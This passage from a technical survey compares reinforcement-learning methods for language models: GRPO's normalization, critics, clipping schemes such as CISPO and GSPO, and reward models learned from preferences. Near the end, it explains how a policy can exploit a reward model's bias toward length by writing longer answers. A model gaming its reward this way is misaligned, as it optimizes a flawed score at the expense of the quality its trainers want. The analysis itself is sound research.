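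Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the functions in their table to the plain success rate, and they expect the best choice to depend on the task. If the policy could solve every problem with certainty, doing so would maximize all of these functions. The choice matters when doing better on some problems means doing worse on others, or when training stops early, and the mathematics doesn't determine which tradeoff is right.

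The choice has clearer consequences when the reward has several parts. *APR* (2026) describes the case where training subtracts a small length penalty from the reward for a correct answer. Suppose all four responses to a prompt are correct, with lengths of 100, 200, 300 and 200 tokens, and the penalty is 0.0001 per token. The rewards are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.98, and the advantages after the division are 1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0, the same values as in the running example. A penalty ten times as large would give the same advantages. The coefficient is meant to keep the penalty mild, but it has no effect in such a group, so training pushes the policy toward short responses as strongly as it otherwise pushes it toward correct ones.

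The same property can be an advantage. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

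Without the division, accuracy was almost the same, but the model never learned the format, probably because differences in the format reward were too small to have much effect beside those in the correctness reward. The division enlarges such small differences, which helps the policy learn the format here but was unwanted in the length example, where the designers meant the difference to stay small. GDPO normalizes each reward separately within the group before combining them, so that a large spread in one reward can't mask differences in the other, and it did best on both measures.

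## The unit of action: single tokens or the whole response

GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, while PPO's critic can give each token its own. This difference comes from two ways of describing text generation as a decision problem. In the token-level description, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. In the response-level description, the policy takes one action per prompt, the complete response, and receives one reward for it. Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, points out that researchers used the response-level description years ago for translation systems that learned from user feedback. Cai finds no marked algorithmic difference between that work and the training of large language models.

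### One gradient from two descriptions

For REINFORCE with a reward at the end, the choice of description makes no difference. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so

$$r\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The left side treats the response as one action with reward $r$. The right side treats each token as an action and weights it by all the reward that follows it, which is $r$ for every token. Subtracting a baseline computed from the prompt changes both sides equally.

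Mishra and colleagues call these equal weights a credit assignment failure, because when one good step makes a response succeed, training also reinforces its filler. Equal weights do make the gradient noisier, but its average direction is still correct, because the filler gains nothing on average. Suppose the policy opens with "So" or "Well" at random, which doesn't affect the result, and then gives a right or a wrong answer with equal probability. With a baseline of 0.5, the opening and the answer both get a weight of 0.5 if the answer is right and −0.5 if it is wrong. "So" appears equally often in right and wrong responses, so its updates cancel over many samples, while every update to the answer favors the right one.

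*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result. If the reward of a response is the sum of unknown rewards for its tokens, the total is enough for an unbiased estimate of the token-level gradient. The paper also shows that a token's weight can include any number that depends only on the prompt and the earlier tokens. The proof applies the ordinary baseline argument to one token at a time.

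A critic's prediction is such a number. If PPO subtracts it from the actual final reward, the critic is a baseline that changes during the response, and the expected gradient is still that of REINFORCE. The descriptions stop being equivalent when the critic's predictions also replace some of the reward.

### How a critic assigns credit

PPO usually computes advantages by generalized advantage estimation. Let $V_t$ be the critic's prediction of the final reward after $t$ tokens, and let $V_T$ be the actual reward $r$. The advantage of token $t$ is

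$$A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, (V_{t+l} - V_{t+l-1})$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the sum is $r - V_{t-1}$, the final reward minus a baseline. With $\lambda = 0$, it is $V_t - V_{t-1}$, the change in the prediction when the token appears. Values of $\lambda$ in between mix the two.

The best of the four responses in the running example has a reward of 2. Suppose it has three tokens, and the critic predicts 1 at the start, still 1 after the first token, and 1.8 after the second.

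| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Critic, $\lambda = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Critic, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Critic, $\lambda = 0$ | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the second token gets most of the credit because the critic's value jumps to 1.8 there. This is correct if the token made the response good, but if the jump is a prediction error, the update reinforces a token that contributed nothing. When $\lambda < 1$, the token-level algorithm therefore follows the true gradient only to the extent that the critic is accurate.

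### The argument for dropping the critic

Li and colleagues say a critic is useful when the environment responds at random or when it takes a long time to see how an episode ends. Their example is the video game StarCraft II, where a game can last an hour, events are partly random and rewards arrive during play. In the setting of ReMax, by contrast, appending a token has no random outcome, the only reward comes at the end, and a model with fewer than 7 billion parameters usually finishes its response within ten seconds. An algorithm can then observe the reward directly instead of predicting it.

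Ahmadian and colleagues added that a strong starting model has few plausible choices at each step, which should already keep the variance of the gradient estimates low. Reducing the variance further would then not justify the bias that the critic introduces. They trained Llama-7B on the Anthropic-HH conversations with $\lambda$ at 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0, and the reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased and the critic's predictions gained weight.

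They also compared response-level REINFORCE, with a running average as the baseline, to PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and no clipping, which uses the critic only as a baseline for each token. This version of PPO won 70.4% of comparisons on TL;DR, 36.4% on the conversations with Pythia and 52.3% with Llama, which was 0.3 to 3 points less than REINFORCE. PPO's clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average. Removing it, and then the importance ratio as well, did no harm and may have raised the reward slightly.

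This is good evidence that short chat responses don't need PPO's additions. It is weaker evidence about critics in general, because a low $\lambda$ hurts only if the critic's predictions are wrong, and PPO probably trained badly in these experiments. Reasoning models also write thousands of tokens per response, far more than the models in this comparison did.

### Long reasoning and tool use

When an automatic check grades the answer to a mathematics problem, the reward still comes only at the end, but it can depend heavily on one step in the middle. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) estimated the probability of success after each step of many solutions and found that most steps hardly changed it. A method that could identify the few important steps would avoid much of the noise that comes from weighting every step equally.

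Deterministic transitions don't remove the need for such a method either. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the policy's choices are still random. Halfway through a solution, the probability of success depends on the tokens drawn so far, and a critic is trained to predict that probability. In practice, determinism helps because the policy can restart from any partial response by taking it as input again.

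Agents that use tools often lose this benefit. A web page may change, a program may time out, and rereading a transcript doesn't restore a deleted file. REINFORCE remains valid in such an environment because the terms that the tools' replies add to a run's log-probability don't depend on the policy's weights, so they drop out of the gradient. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI company MiniMax on training models for such work, therefore treats each state-action pair as one training sample and doesn't require the policy to model the environment. Random replies still add noise to the reward.

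The premise of fast sampling fails most clearly for long responses and long agent tasks. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a reasoning model that can write 80,000 tokens per response. If an agent works on a task for hours, a group of 16 requires 16 such runs for each prompt. Li and colleagues themselves consider a critic useful for such slow problems. Wei and colleagues' experiments with terminal tasks fit this view, since PPO led at all but the largest batch size.

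A strong starting model also helps less when responses are long, so low variance in short chats doesn't guarantee low variance in long reasoning. The gradient of a response's log-probability is a sum of one term per token. Each term averages to zero given the earlier tokens, so the terms are uncorrelated and the expected squared norm of their sum grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Other things equal, the gradient estimate from a 10,000-token response has 100 times the variance of one from a 100-token response.

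Mishra and colleagues raise another objection for tasks with several turns. GRPO's baseline estimates the expected reward from the initial prompt, and they say this introduces a bias that grows with every turn when each turn has its own reward. Suppose each of three turns earns 1 on average, so the baseline is 3, and a run earns 2 in each of its first two turns. If an action in the third turn earns the average reward of 1, the total is 5 and the action gets a weight of 2, although its true advantage is 0.

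The weight is wrong for that step, but the expected gradient is still correct. The excess of 2 was already fixed when the third turn began, so it applies equally to every action the policy could have taken, and its average effect is zero. This follows from He and colleagues' result and from the baseline proof in Mishra and colleagues' derivation. A baseline that depends only on the prompt therefore keeps the gradient unbiased over any number of turns, but it gives individual steps the wrong weight, which raises the variance. Subtracting the rewards from earlier turns removes part of this variance without a critic.

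### Methods that assign finer credit

Rennie and colleagues tried an early method of this kind for captions, a time-dependent version of SCST with a separate baseline for each word. For the word at position $t$, the method keeps the sampled words before $t$ and completes the caption greedily from there. The advantage is the score of the sampled caption minus the score of this completion. The method did not significantly improve results on COCO, where captions have only about ten words and there is little credit to divide among them, but they expected the idea to matter more for other sequence tasks.

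VinePPO applies nearly the same idea to reasoning, with random samples in place of the greedy completion. It splits a solution into steps and has the policy finish the solution nine times from the start of each step. The average reward of the nine completions estimates the value of that partial solution. This value estimate is unbiased with any number of completions. The advantage of a step is the change in value from its start to its end.

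Kazemnejad and colleagues tested VinePPO on GSM8K and MATH with models of 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters. It was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models on both datasets. Each training step took up to five times as long as PPO's with the small model and up to twice as long with the large one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the small model and two thirds with the large one, because it needed far fewer steps. The comparison with GRPO and RLOO is less fair, because all methods trained on the same number of responses, not counting VinePPO's extra completions. GRPO and RLOO could have used those completions as additional training samples.

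The experiments also show what was wrong with PPO's critic. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured the value of partial solutions with 256 completions each, then tested whether the critic could pick the best of five possible next steps. For most of the training, it did little better than chance. Yet its predictions explained 70 to 90% of the variation in rewards by a standard measure. Both results make sense if the critic had mainly learned to tell easy problems from hard ones. The group mean provides that information without a second network, which would explain why removing such a critic hurts performance so little.

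Resampling takes much more compute as solutions get longer. If a solution has ten equal steps and every completion is as long as the rest of the original, nine completions per step require about 50 times as many tokens as the solution itself. With steps of a fixed length, the number of extra tokens grows with the square of the solution's length. For an agent, each restart would also require a copy of the environment as it was at that point.

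The alternative is a better critic, and Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) showed in *VAPO* that one can work on long responses. They trained Qwen2.5-32B at ByteDance and tested it on AIME 2024, averaging its score over 32 attempts.

| Method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5 |
| GRPO, as reported by DeepSeek | 47 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without training the critic first | 11 |
| VAPO without separate values of $\lambda$ | 33 |
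| VAPO without adapting $\lambda$ to the length | 45 |

PPO failed because its critic made poor predictions. The critic started from a reward model that was trained to score complete responses and scored partial ones inaccurately. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a token 100 positions before the end receives only $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, of the final reward directly, so the critic learned mostly from its own wrong predictions. The policy stopped reasoning and gave short answers. VAPO first trains the critic on responses from a fixed policy, and it always uses $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's training so that the critic learns from actual rewards. Removing either of these changes lowers VAPO's performance more than removing any of its others.

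VAPO sets $\lambda = 1 - 20/T$ for the policy, where $T$ is the response length in tokens. This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The direct weight of the final reward falls by a factor of about 2.7 with every 5% of the response moving back from the end, so tokens in the first half depend almost entirely on the critic. Ahmadian and colleagues found that relying on the critic's predictions hurt, but VAPO relies on them heavily and does well. The quality of the critic probably explains the difference.

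The critic may not account for all of VAPO's lead over DAPO. VAPO also adds a cross-entropy loss on correct responses, and scores 54 without that loss. *FIPO* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, also objects that critics like VAPO's come from models already trained on examples of long reasoning, so the policy may benefit from outside knowledge. However, Yue and colleagues state that none of their experiments used supervised fine-tuning data.

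FIPO assigns different weights to tokens without a critic. For each token, it adds up how much training has changed the log-probabilities of that token and the later ones since the policy sampled the response, with distant tokens counting less, and uses the sum to rescale the token's advantage. The sum measures how the policy has changed, which is only indirect evidence of which tokens helped. On the same base model and benchmark, FIPO's accuracy peaked at 58% and settled at about 56%, compared with 50% for DAPO. Responses also grew from about 4,000 to more than 10,000 tokens, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning. Without a safeguard that excludes extreme values, a training run collapsed after about 70 steps.

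In *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR*, Mou, Chen and colleagues (2026) pass part of each token's update back to earlier tokens. The share shrinks with distance, and only the 20% of tokens where the policy was most uncertain receive it. Pass@16, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 16 attempts, was 1.8 points higher than with GRPO for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 6.2 points higher for a 4-billion-parameter one. An older method that passes updates back to all earlier tokens gained 5.3 points over GRPO with the larger model but did worse than GRPO with the smaller one. These results are too uneven to establish yet that choosing tokens by uncertainty is a good way to assign credit.

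### Reusing samples

SCST did not need importance ratios because it trained on each batch of captions once, while the samples still came from the current policy. Large training runs often make several updates per batch. Zheng, Liu and colleagues explain in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) that large models with long responses need big batches to use the hardware fully, and that splitting a batch into several updates makes better use of its samples. They made four updates per batch, and MiniMax made 16 when it trained M1. The samples become more outdated with each update.

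In the response-level description, the exact correction multiplies each sample's gradient by the importance ratio of the whole response. This ratio is the product of the token ratios:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t$$

If every token of a ten-word caption has become 1% more probable, the product of the token ratios is 1.10. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the product is about 21,000, or 0.00004 if every token has become 1% less probable. A few responses would dominate the update. PPO and GRPO instead multiply each token's gradient by that token's own ratio. This keeps the weights moderate, but it doesn't account for the changed probability of the text before each token.

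Limiting the ratios also affects the baseline. Suppose a token has two possible values, A and B, which were equally likely when the policy sampled it, and A now has probability 0.75. The ratios are 1.5 and 0.5. With the single weight from the earlier two-response example, the derivatives of the log-probabilities are 0.25 and −0.75. The average of ratio times derivative is

$$0.5 \cdot 1.5 \cdot 0.25 - 0.5 \cdot 0.5 \cdot 0.75 = 0$$

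so a baseline has no effect on the expected gradient. If the algorithm caps the ratio at 1.2, the average becomes −0.0375, and subtracting a baseline $b$ adds $0.0375\,b$ to the expected gradient. The guarantee that held for SCST, ReMax and RLOO therefore fails as soon as training reuses samples and caps their weights. The error is small while the policy stays close to the one that sampled.

### What to clip: tokens, weights or responses

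PPO's limit on the ratio restricts rare tokens the most. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token in a good response stops contributing once its probability has risen from 1% to 1.2%, while a token with a probability of 90% can never reach its limit. Common tokens can therefore keep gaining probability after rare ones have reached their limit, and the policy's responses become more alike. DAPO raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 but leaves the lower limit at 0.8, because a looser lower limit could push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero. VAPO uses the same limits, and restoring the upper limit to 1.2 reduced its score from 60 to 46.

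*When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) points out that, even within the limits, multiplying by the ratio gives the most weight to tokens in a good response that have already gained probability. A token with a ratio of 1.2 gets 1.5 times the weight of one with a ratio of 0.8, although the second has lost probability. The next update widens the gap between them.

MiniMax found that clipping was the main reason GRPO failed to teach its model long reasoning. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often begin a correction or a new approach, were rare in the starting model. Their ratios exceeded the limit after the first update on a batch, so they contributed nothing to the other 15 updates. Raising the limit, as DAPO does, did not help enough. Ahmadian and colleagues had found that removing clipping did no harm because it hardly ever applied. MiniMax may have seen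 much more damage because it made many more updates per batch and because the important words started out rare.

MiniMax's solution, CISPO (clipped importance sampling policy optimization), limits the weight of a token but never discards its gradient. For one response, leaving out the division by the number of tokens, the gradient is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min(\rho_t,\, c)\, A\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

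MiniMax tuned the cap $c$, which is a constant. Lambert describes the cap as trading some bias for lower variance. In a test on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO beat GRPO and DAPO after equal numbers of training steps and matched DAPO's performance in half the steps. According to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a separate 2025 comparison by Khatri and colleagues found that CISPO reached the highest final performance among the past year's algorithms.

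GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), which Zheng and colleagues developed at Alibaba, moves the ratio to the response level. To keep it from exploding, they take the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

GSPO then applies PPO's clipping to this number, so it keeps or drops a response as a whole. The geometric mean stays very close to 1, so Zheng and colleagues set the limits at 0.9997 and 1.0004. A response of 1,000 tokens can become about 1.5 times as probable before its mean reaches the upper limit, and one of 10,000 tokens about 55 times.

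The table compares the methods for a response of 1,000 tokens with an advantage of 1. One token's probability has risen from 1% to 3%, and the others haven't changed. The weights are not divided by length, and CISPO's cap of 2 is only an example.

| Method | Weight of the changed token | Weight of each other token |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 1 |
| Token ratio without a limit | 3 | 1 |
| GRPO, limit 1.2 | 0 | 1 |
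| DAPO, limit 1.28 | 0 | 1 |
| CISPO, cap 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GSPO, limit 1.0004 | 0 | 0 |

The geometric mean is 1.0011, so GSPO drops the whole response because of one token. In a response of 10,000 tokens, the same change would give 1.0001, and GSPO would keep the whole response. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, GSPO clipped about 100 times the share of tokens that GRPO did and still learned faster.

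"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" (GSPO) argues that GRPO's objective is ill-posed, because an importance ratio needs an average over many samples, while GRPO has only one sample for each next-token distribution. This overstates the problem, since REINFORCE also uses one sample per distribution, and averaging over a batch reduces the noise in both cases. The paper's evidence from mixture-of-experts models is more convincing. These models send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. In the paper's 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, about 10% of the experts active for a given response changed after a single update. Token ratios then fluctuated so much that GRPO trained properly only if the new policy reused the old policy's choice of experts. GSPO did not need this workaround and reached higher accuracy with the same compute.

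The ratio itself seems to contribute little to this success. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained the same kind of model with GSPO's clipping, once with the ratio as a weight and once without, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. This fits the formula, in which a weight so close to 1 changes almost nothing. GSPO then amounts to REINFORCE with a group baseline, an average over length, and a rule that drops responses whose probability has changed too much.

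A drawback of GSPO is that it treats all tokens of a response alike. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that this hides differences between tokens and that the tight limits can slow learning. Two other methods compute ratios for parts of a response. *HISPO* (2026) uses segments based on the policy's uncertainty, and *Workflow-R1* (2026) uses subsequences in multi-turn tasks. Zheng and colleagues also offer a variant of GSPO for multi-turn training that allows a different advantage for each token.

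### Differences between sampling and training software

Samples can be slightly off-policy even before the first update. Large training runs usually generate responses with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. The two programs round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token under the same weights. MiniMax found that such a mismatch kept the reward from rising in its M1 training until its engineers fixed it.

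The common practice is to have the training program recompute the old policy's probabilities. This makes every ratio exactly 1 at the first step, but it hides the difference instead of correcting it. If $\pi_{\text{sampler}}$ is the probability that the sampling program used and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the one that the training program computes for the same weights, the full ratio for a token is

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{sampler}}} = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\pi_{\text{sampler}}}$$

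and the usual PPO ratio covers only the first factor. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GSPO could use the sampling program's probabilities directly, since a ratio for the whole response should tolerate small errors in individual tokens. This would save the recomputation, but they offer it as a possibility and don't report a test.

*Regularized Score Centering* (2026) compares several corrections for samples that don't come from the current policy. One multiplies each token's gradient by its full ratio, and another caps that ratio as CISPO does. A third corrects each token for the sampler and applies PPO's clipping separately, relative to a more recent copy of the policy. The response-level option computes one ratio for the whole response and either weights the response by that ratio or discards the response.

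Open training reports differ in the unit they choose. Alibaba used GSPO for its Qwen3 models in 2025. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of agents that learn several tasks in sequence, also adopted GSPO, on the grounds that token ratios accumulate too much noise over long runs. MiniMax kept CISPO, which weights each token by its own ratio, for its M2 models, which also work as agents. The M2 version caps the ratio from above and sets the lower limit to zero. Ratios are never negative, so the lower limit has no effect, and tokens that have become improbable under the current policy can lose almost all their weight.

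## What a reward learned from comparisons does to the baseline

Reward models usually learn their scores from people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. These choices show which response is better and, over many judgements, by how much, but they do not determine the zero point of the scores. This does not affect baselines made from other responses to the same prompt. A separate problem is that dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, can enlarge the reward model's errors.

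### From reference texts to ratings

Translation researchers moved gradually from metrics to ratings, starting with simulated ratings. In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) took a French-to-English model trained on parliamentary debates and adapted it to news commentary and TED talks. For each sentence, the model sampled one translation and received one score, computed from a hidden reference translation. The score simulated a rating from a user who sees one translation and will not rate five alternatives. The researchers therefore couldn't compute a baseline from other samples for the same sentence, so they subtracted the running average of all earlier scores. The baseline increased the improvement from 2.5–2.9 BLEU to 3.5–4.1 on news, and from 4.2–5.2 to about 5.9 on talks.

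Human ratings are less consistent than scores computed by a program. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber measured this inconsistency in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017), using 7,200 translations that several crowd workers had rated. A translation with an average rating of 50 out of 100 could easily get individual ratings from 20 to 80. The researchers added noise of this size to sentence-level BLEU and trained with a critic as the baseline. The noise reduced the gains from training by about 30%. Rounding the scores to six levels had no effect, and ratings that were consistently too harsh or too generous did little damage unless the distortion was extreme.

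Real ratings were harder to use. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used 148,000 star ratings that eBay customers gave to Spanish translations of product titles. Training on these ratings produced a BLEU score of 28.2, compared with 28.4 for the starting model, and training on randomized ratings gave the same result. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, their average ratings did not correlate with the customers'. Some customers may have been rating the product or the picture instead of the translation. A reward model trained on the customer ratings did not help either, because it gave high scores to translations with serious faults.

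The customers' searches were more informative. If someone searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked on a title, the title should preferably contain "candado" rather than another Spanish word for lock. With a reward for such matches, 68% of query words appeared in the translated titles, compared with 63% for a model trained on the same logged translations without the reward.

In a more controlled study, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) collected judgements of 800 translations from German. Sixteen students rated them on a five-point scale, and fourteen chose between two translations of the same sentence. Raters agreed with one another about equally well on both tasks. Because some raters are stricter than others, agreement on the five-point scale improved when the researchers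 subtracted each rater's mean and divided by that rater's standard deviation, as GRPO does with the rewards for each prompt.

They trained one reward model on the ratings and another on the choices, and then used each to train the translation model.

| Source of the reward | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.0 |
| The 800 rated translations alone | 27.5 |
| Reward model trained on choices | 27.8 |
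| Reward model trained on ratings | 28.1 |
| Comparison with reference translations | 32.5 |

A reward model can score translations that nobody has rated, which probably explains why it did better than using the 800 ratings directly. It was still far less useful than reference translations. The model trained on choices was the weaker of the two, and Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that it overfitted the small dataset.

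Summarization gave a more encouraging result. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, used human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. Their reward model takes the article and the summary as input, without a reference summary. They trained some versions to predict the ratings and others to predict which of two summaries of an article was rated higher. Training on comparisons usually worked better. The best model's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.51, compared with 0.26 to 0.29 for the ROUGE measures.

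The researchers then replaced ROUGE with the learned reward in an existing summarizer and changed little else. The average human rating rose from 1.75 to 2.20 on a three-point scale, while ROUGE-1 fell from 40.9 to 39.2. The increase in human ratings was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain because only three people rated the summaries, which covered just 20 articles.

### Scores without a zero

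Both reward models trained on choices used the Bradley-Terry model, which later became the standard for language model training. It assumes that the probability of preferring response $y$ to response $y'$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 50%. It rises to 73% if the first scores 1 point higher and to 88% if it scores 2 points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed human choices as probable as possible.

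Adding a number $c(x)$ to the scores of all responses to prompt $x$ changes neither the differences between those scores nor the probability of any choice between two of the responses. The data therefore can't determine $c(x)$, which may be 0 for one prompt and 10 for another. Zeng and colleagues note that preferences don't generally determine a unique reward function, but can once the score of one reference response is known. Subtracting the greedy response's score, as SCST and ReMax do, in effect makes that response the reference by setting its score to zero for every prompt.

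Suppose the policy trains equally often on two prompts. The sampled responses to the first earn the same rewards as before, 2, 1, 0 and 1, and the greedy response earns 1.5. The responses to the second are just as good, but the reward model scores them 10 points higher, at 12, 11, 10 and 11, with 11.5 for the greedy response. The average reward of the sampled responses over both prompts is 6.

| Baseline | Advantages for the first prompt | Advantages for the second prompt |
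|---|---|---|
| Greedy response | 0.5, −0.5, −1.5, −0.5 | 0.5, −0.5, −1.5, −0.5 |
| Mean of the other three | 4/3, 0, −4/3, 0 | 4/3, 0, −4/3, 0 |
| Group mean | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1, 0, −1, 0 |
| Moving average over all prompts, 6 | −4, −5, −6, −5 | 6, 5, 4, 5 |

With the moving average, training lowers the probability of every sampled response to the first prompt and raises that of every sampled response to the second. The expected gradient is still correct, because a constant baseline doesn't change it, but the gradient estimates are much noisier. The average squared advantage is 25.5, compared with 0.5 for a baseline equal to each prompt's average reward. If all prompts had the same offset, subtracting the moving average would remove it.

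A critic can also remove the offsets, because the prompt is part of its input. But it has to learn them from data, whereas a baseline computed from responses to the same prompt removes them exactly, starting at the first training step.

The offsets may partly explain why the reward model trained on choices did poorly in the 800-translation study. Kreutzer and colleagues sampled five translations per sentence, but their baseline was a running average of rewards, which doesn't remove offsets between sentences. They also judged the reward models by how well they ranked 1,314 test translations together, and training on choices between two translations of one sentence does little to put different sentences on the same scale. The experiments can't separate this explanation from overfitting.

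CIDEr has no such free constant, because for any image, a score of zero means that the caption shares no n-grams with the human captions. Average scores still differ between images because some are harder to describe in the words people chose, so a per-image baseline was useful in captioning too. Those differences came from the images and captions, whereas the offsets of a Bradley-Terry reward model can arise arbitrarily during training.

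The size of the offsets in practice is an empirical question. One network scores all prompts, so the offsets can't vary freely from prompt to prompt, and similar prompts probably get similar ones. But the loss doesn't push them to be equal. The negative rewards in the ReMax experiment with OPT, for example, didn't by themselves mean that the responses were bad.

The offsets also don't change which policy is best. Zeng and colleagues give the policy that maximizes the average reward minus a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$:

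$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

Adding $c(x)$ to the rewards multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, which cancels, so it doesn't matter where zero falls on the reward scale. The size of the differences between rewards does matter, because multiplying all rewards by 2 has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

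### What the comparison argument supports

Shao and colleagues give a reason for using GRPO besides avoiding the need for a critic. They say that group-relative advantages suit reward models because these models usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same question.

The argument justifies subtracting the group mean, but it applies equally to the leave-one-out and greedy baselines, so it gives no reason to prefer GRPO to RLOO or ReMax. It also describes DeepSeekMath's own reward model poorly, because the labels used to train that model came from a rule that checked whether answers were correct, and correctness has the same meaning for every question.

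The argument does not justify dividing by the standard deviation. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't determine where zero is on the reward scale, but it does fix the unit, since a difference of 1 always means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response. Suppose four responses earn rewards of 1.01, 1.00, 0.99 and 1.00. After the division, they have the same advantages as responses with rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 1. According to the reward model, people would prefer the best response to the worst 50.5% of the time in the first group and 88% of the time in the second. GRPO discards this information and makes equally large updates for both groups.

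With $\beta = 1$ and the original rewards, the formula for the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the best response over the worst by $e^2$, or 7.4, for the clear preference and by 1.02 for the near-tie. If we first divide each group's rewards by their standard deviation, treated as a constant, the factor is 17 in both cases, so the best policy departs as far from the reference model for a nearly even preference as for a clear one.

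One can defend dividing by the standard deviation if the unit of reward is unreliable. Suppose people judge poems less consistently than arithmetic. Their choices between two poems will split closer to 50/50, so the fitted score differences will be small even if the poems differ greatly in quality. Dividing by the standard deviation would give both kinds of prompts similar weight. This defence assumes that a small spread in scores reflects inconsistent raters more often than responses of nearly equal quality, and one can't distinguish the two from the comparison data alone.

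### Errors in near-ties

A reward model's scores contain errors, and the division magnifies them in the near-tie. Suppose each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the original group, where the best and worst responses are 2 points apart, the errors would almost never reverse their order. In the near-tie, where they are 0.02 apart, the worse response would get the higher score 44% of the time.

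In groups of four, errors of this size add 0.0075 on average to the variance of the rewards. The true differences contribute 0.5 in the original group and 0.00005 in the near-tie, so errors make up 1.5% of the variance in the first and more than 99% in the second. After the division, the average squared advantage is 1 in every group, so the near-tie contributes a full-size update that is almost entirely error.

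If a batch has one group like the original and nine near-ties, and the gradients of all responses are about equally long, dividing by each group's standard deviation raises the errors' share of the total squared advantage from about 13% to about 90%. Dividing all advantages in the batch by one common number, as REINFORCE++ does, keeps the share at 13% if the training loop has first subtracted each prompt's mean. If the loop computes the standard deviation from raw rewards instead, differences in the prompts' offsets inflate the divisor.

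Near-ties should become more common during training because the policy concentrates its probability on fewer kinds of responses, which makes the responses in a group more alike. The reward model's errors may not shrink at the same rate.

The harm from reward errors also depends on whether they repeat. Nguyen and colleagues drew new noise for every rating, which averages out over many samples. A reward model usually gives the same text the same score each time. Its errors still partly cancel across different responses if they are unrelated to anything the policy can learn. But if the model scores long answers slightly higher, it ranks every group of equally good answers by length, and dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the resulting advantages as large as those from real differences in quality. The policy can then learn to exploit the error by writing longer answers.

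The test in which RLOO was more robust to noise than RAFT also used errors that average out. Ahmadian and colleagues added independent random noise, with standard deviations of 1, 3 and 5, to the reward model's output. This noise can change which response scores highest, but it leaves RLOO's expected gradient unchanged. The test doesn't cover errors that favor a particular style, and it measured success with the same reward model, without the added noise. Unlike GRPO, RLOO also doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so we can't assume GRPO is equally robust.

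### GRPO with a learned preference score

Most of the GRPO experiments in the earlier sections used mathematics problems with checkable answers. In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) applied GRPO to social bias, where no program can check a response. They built their reward model from comparisons by AI judges. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet took turns reading sets of four sentences and picking the most and least biased. The researchers used a statistical method to turn these choices into scores between 0 and 1, then trained a network with about 100 million parameters to predict the scores.

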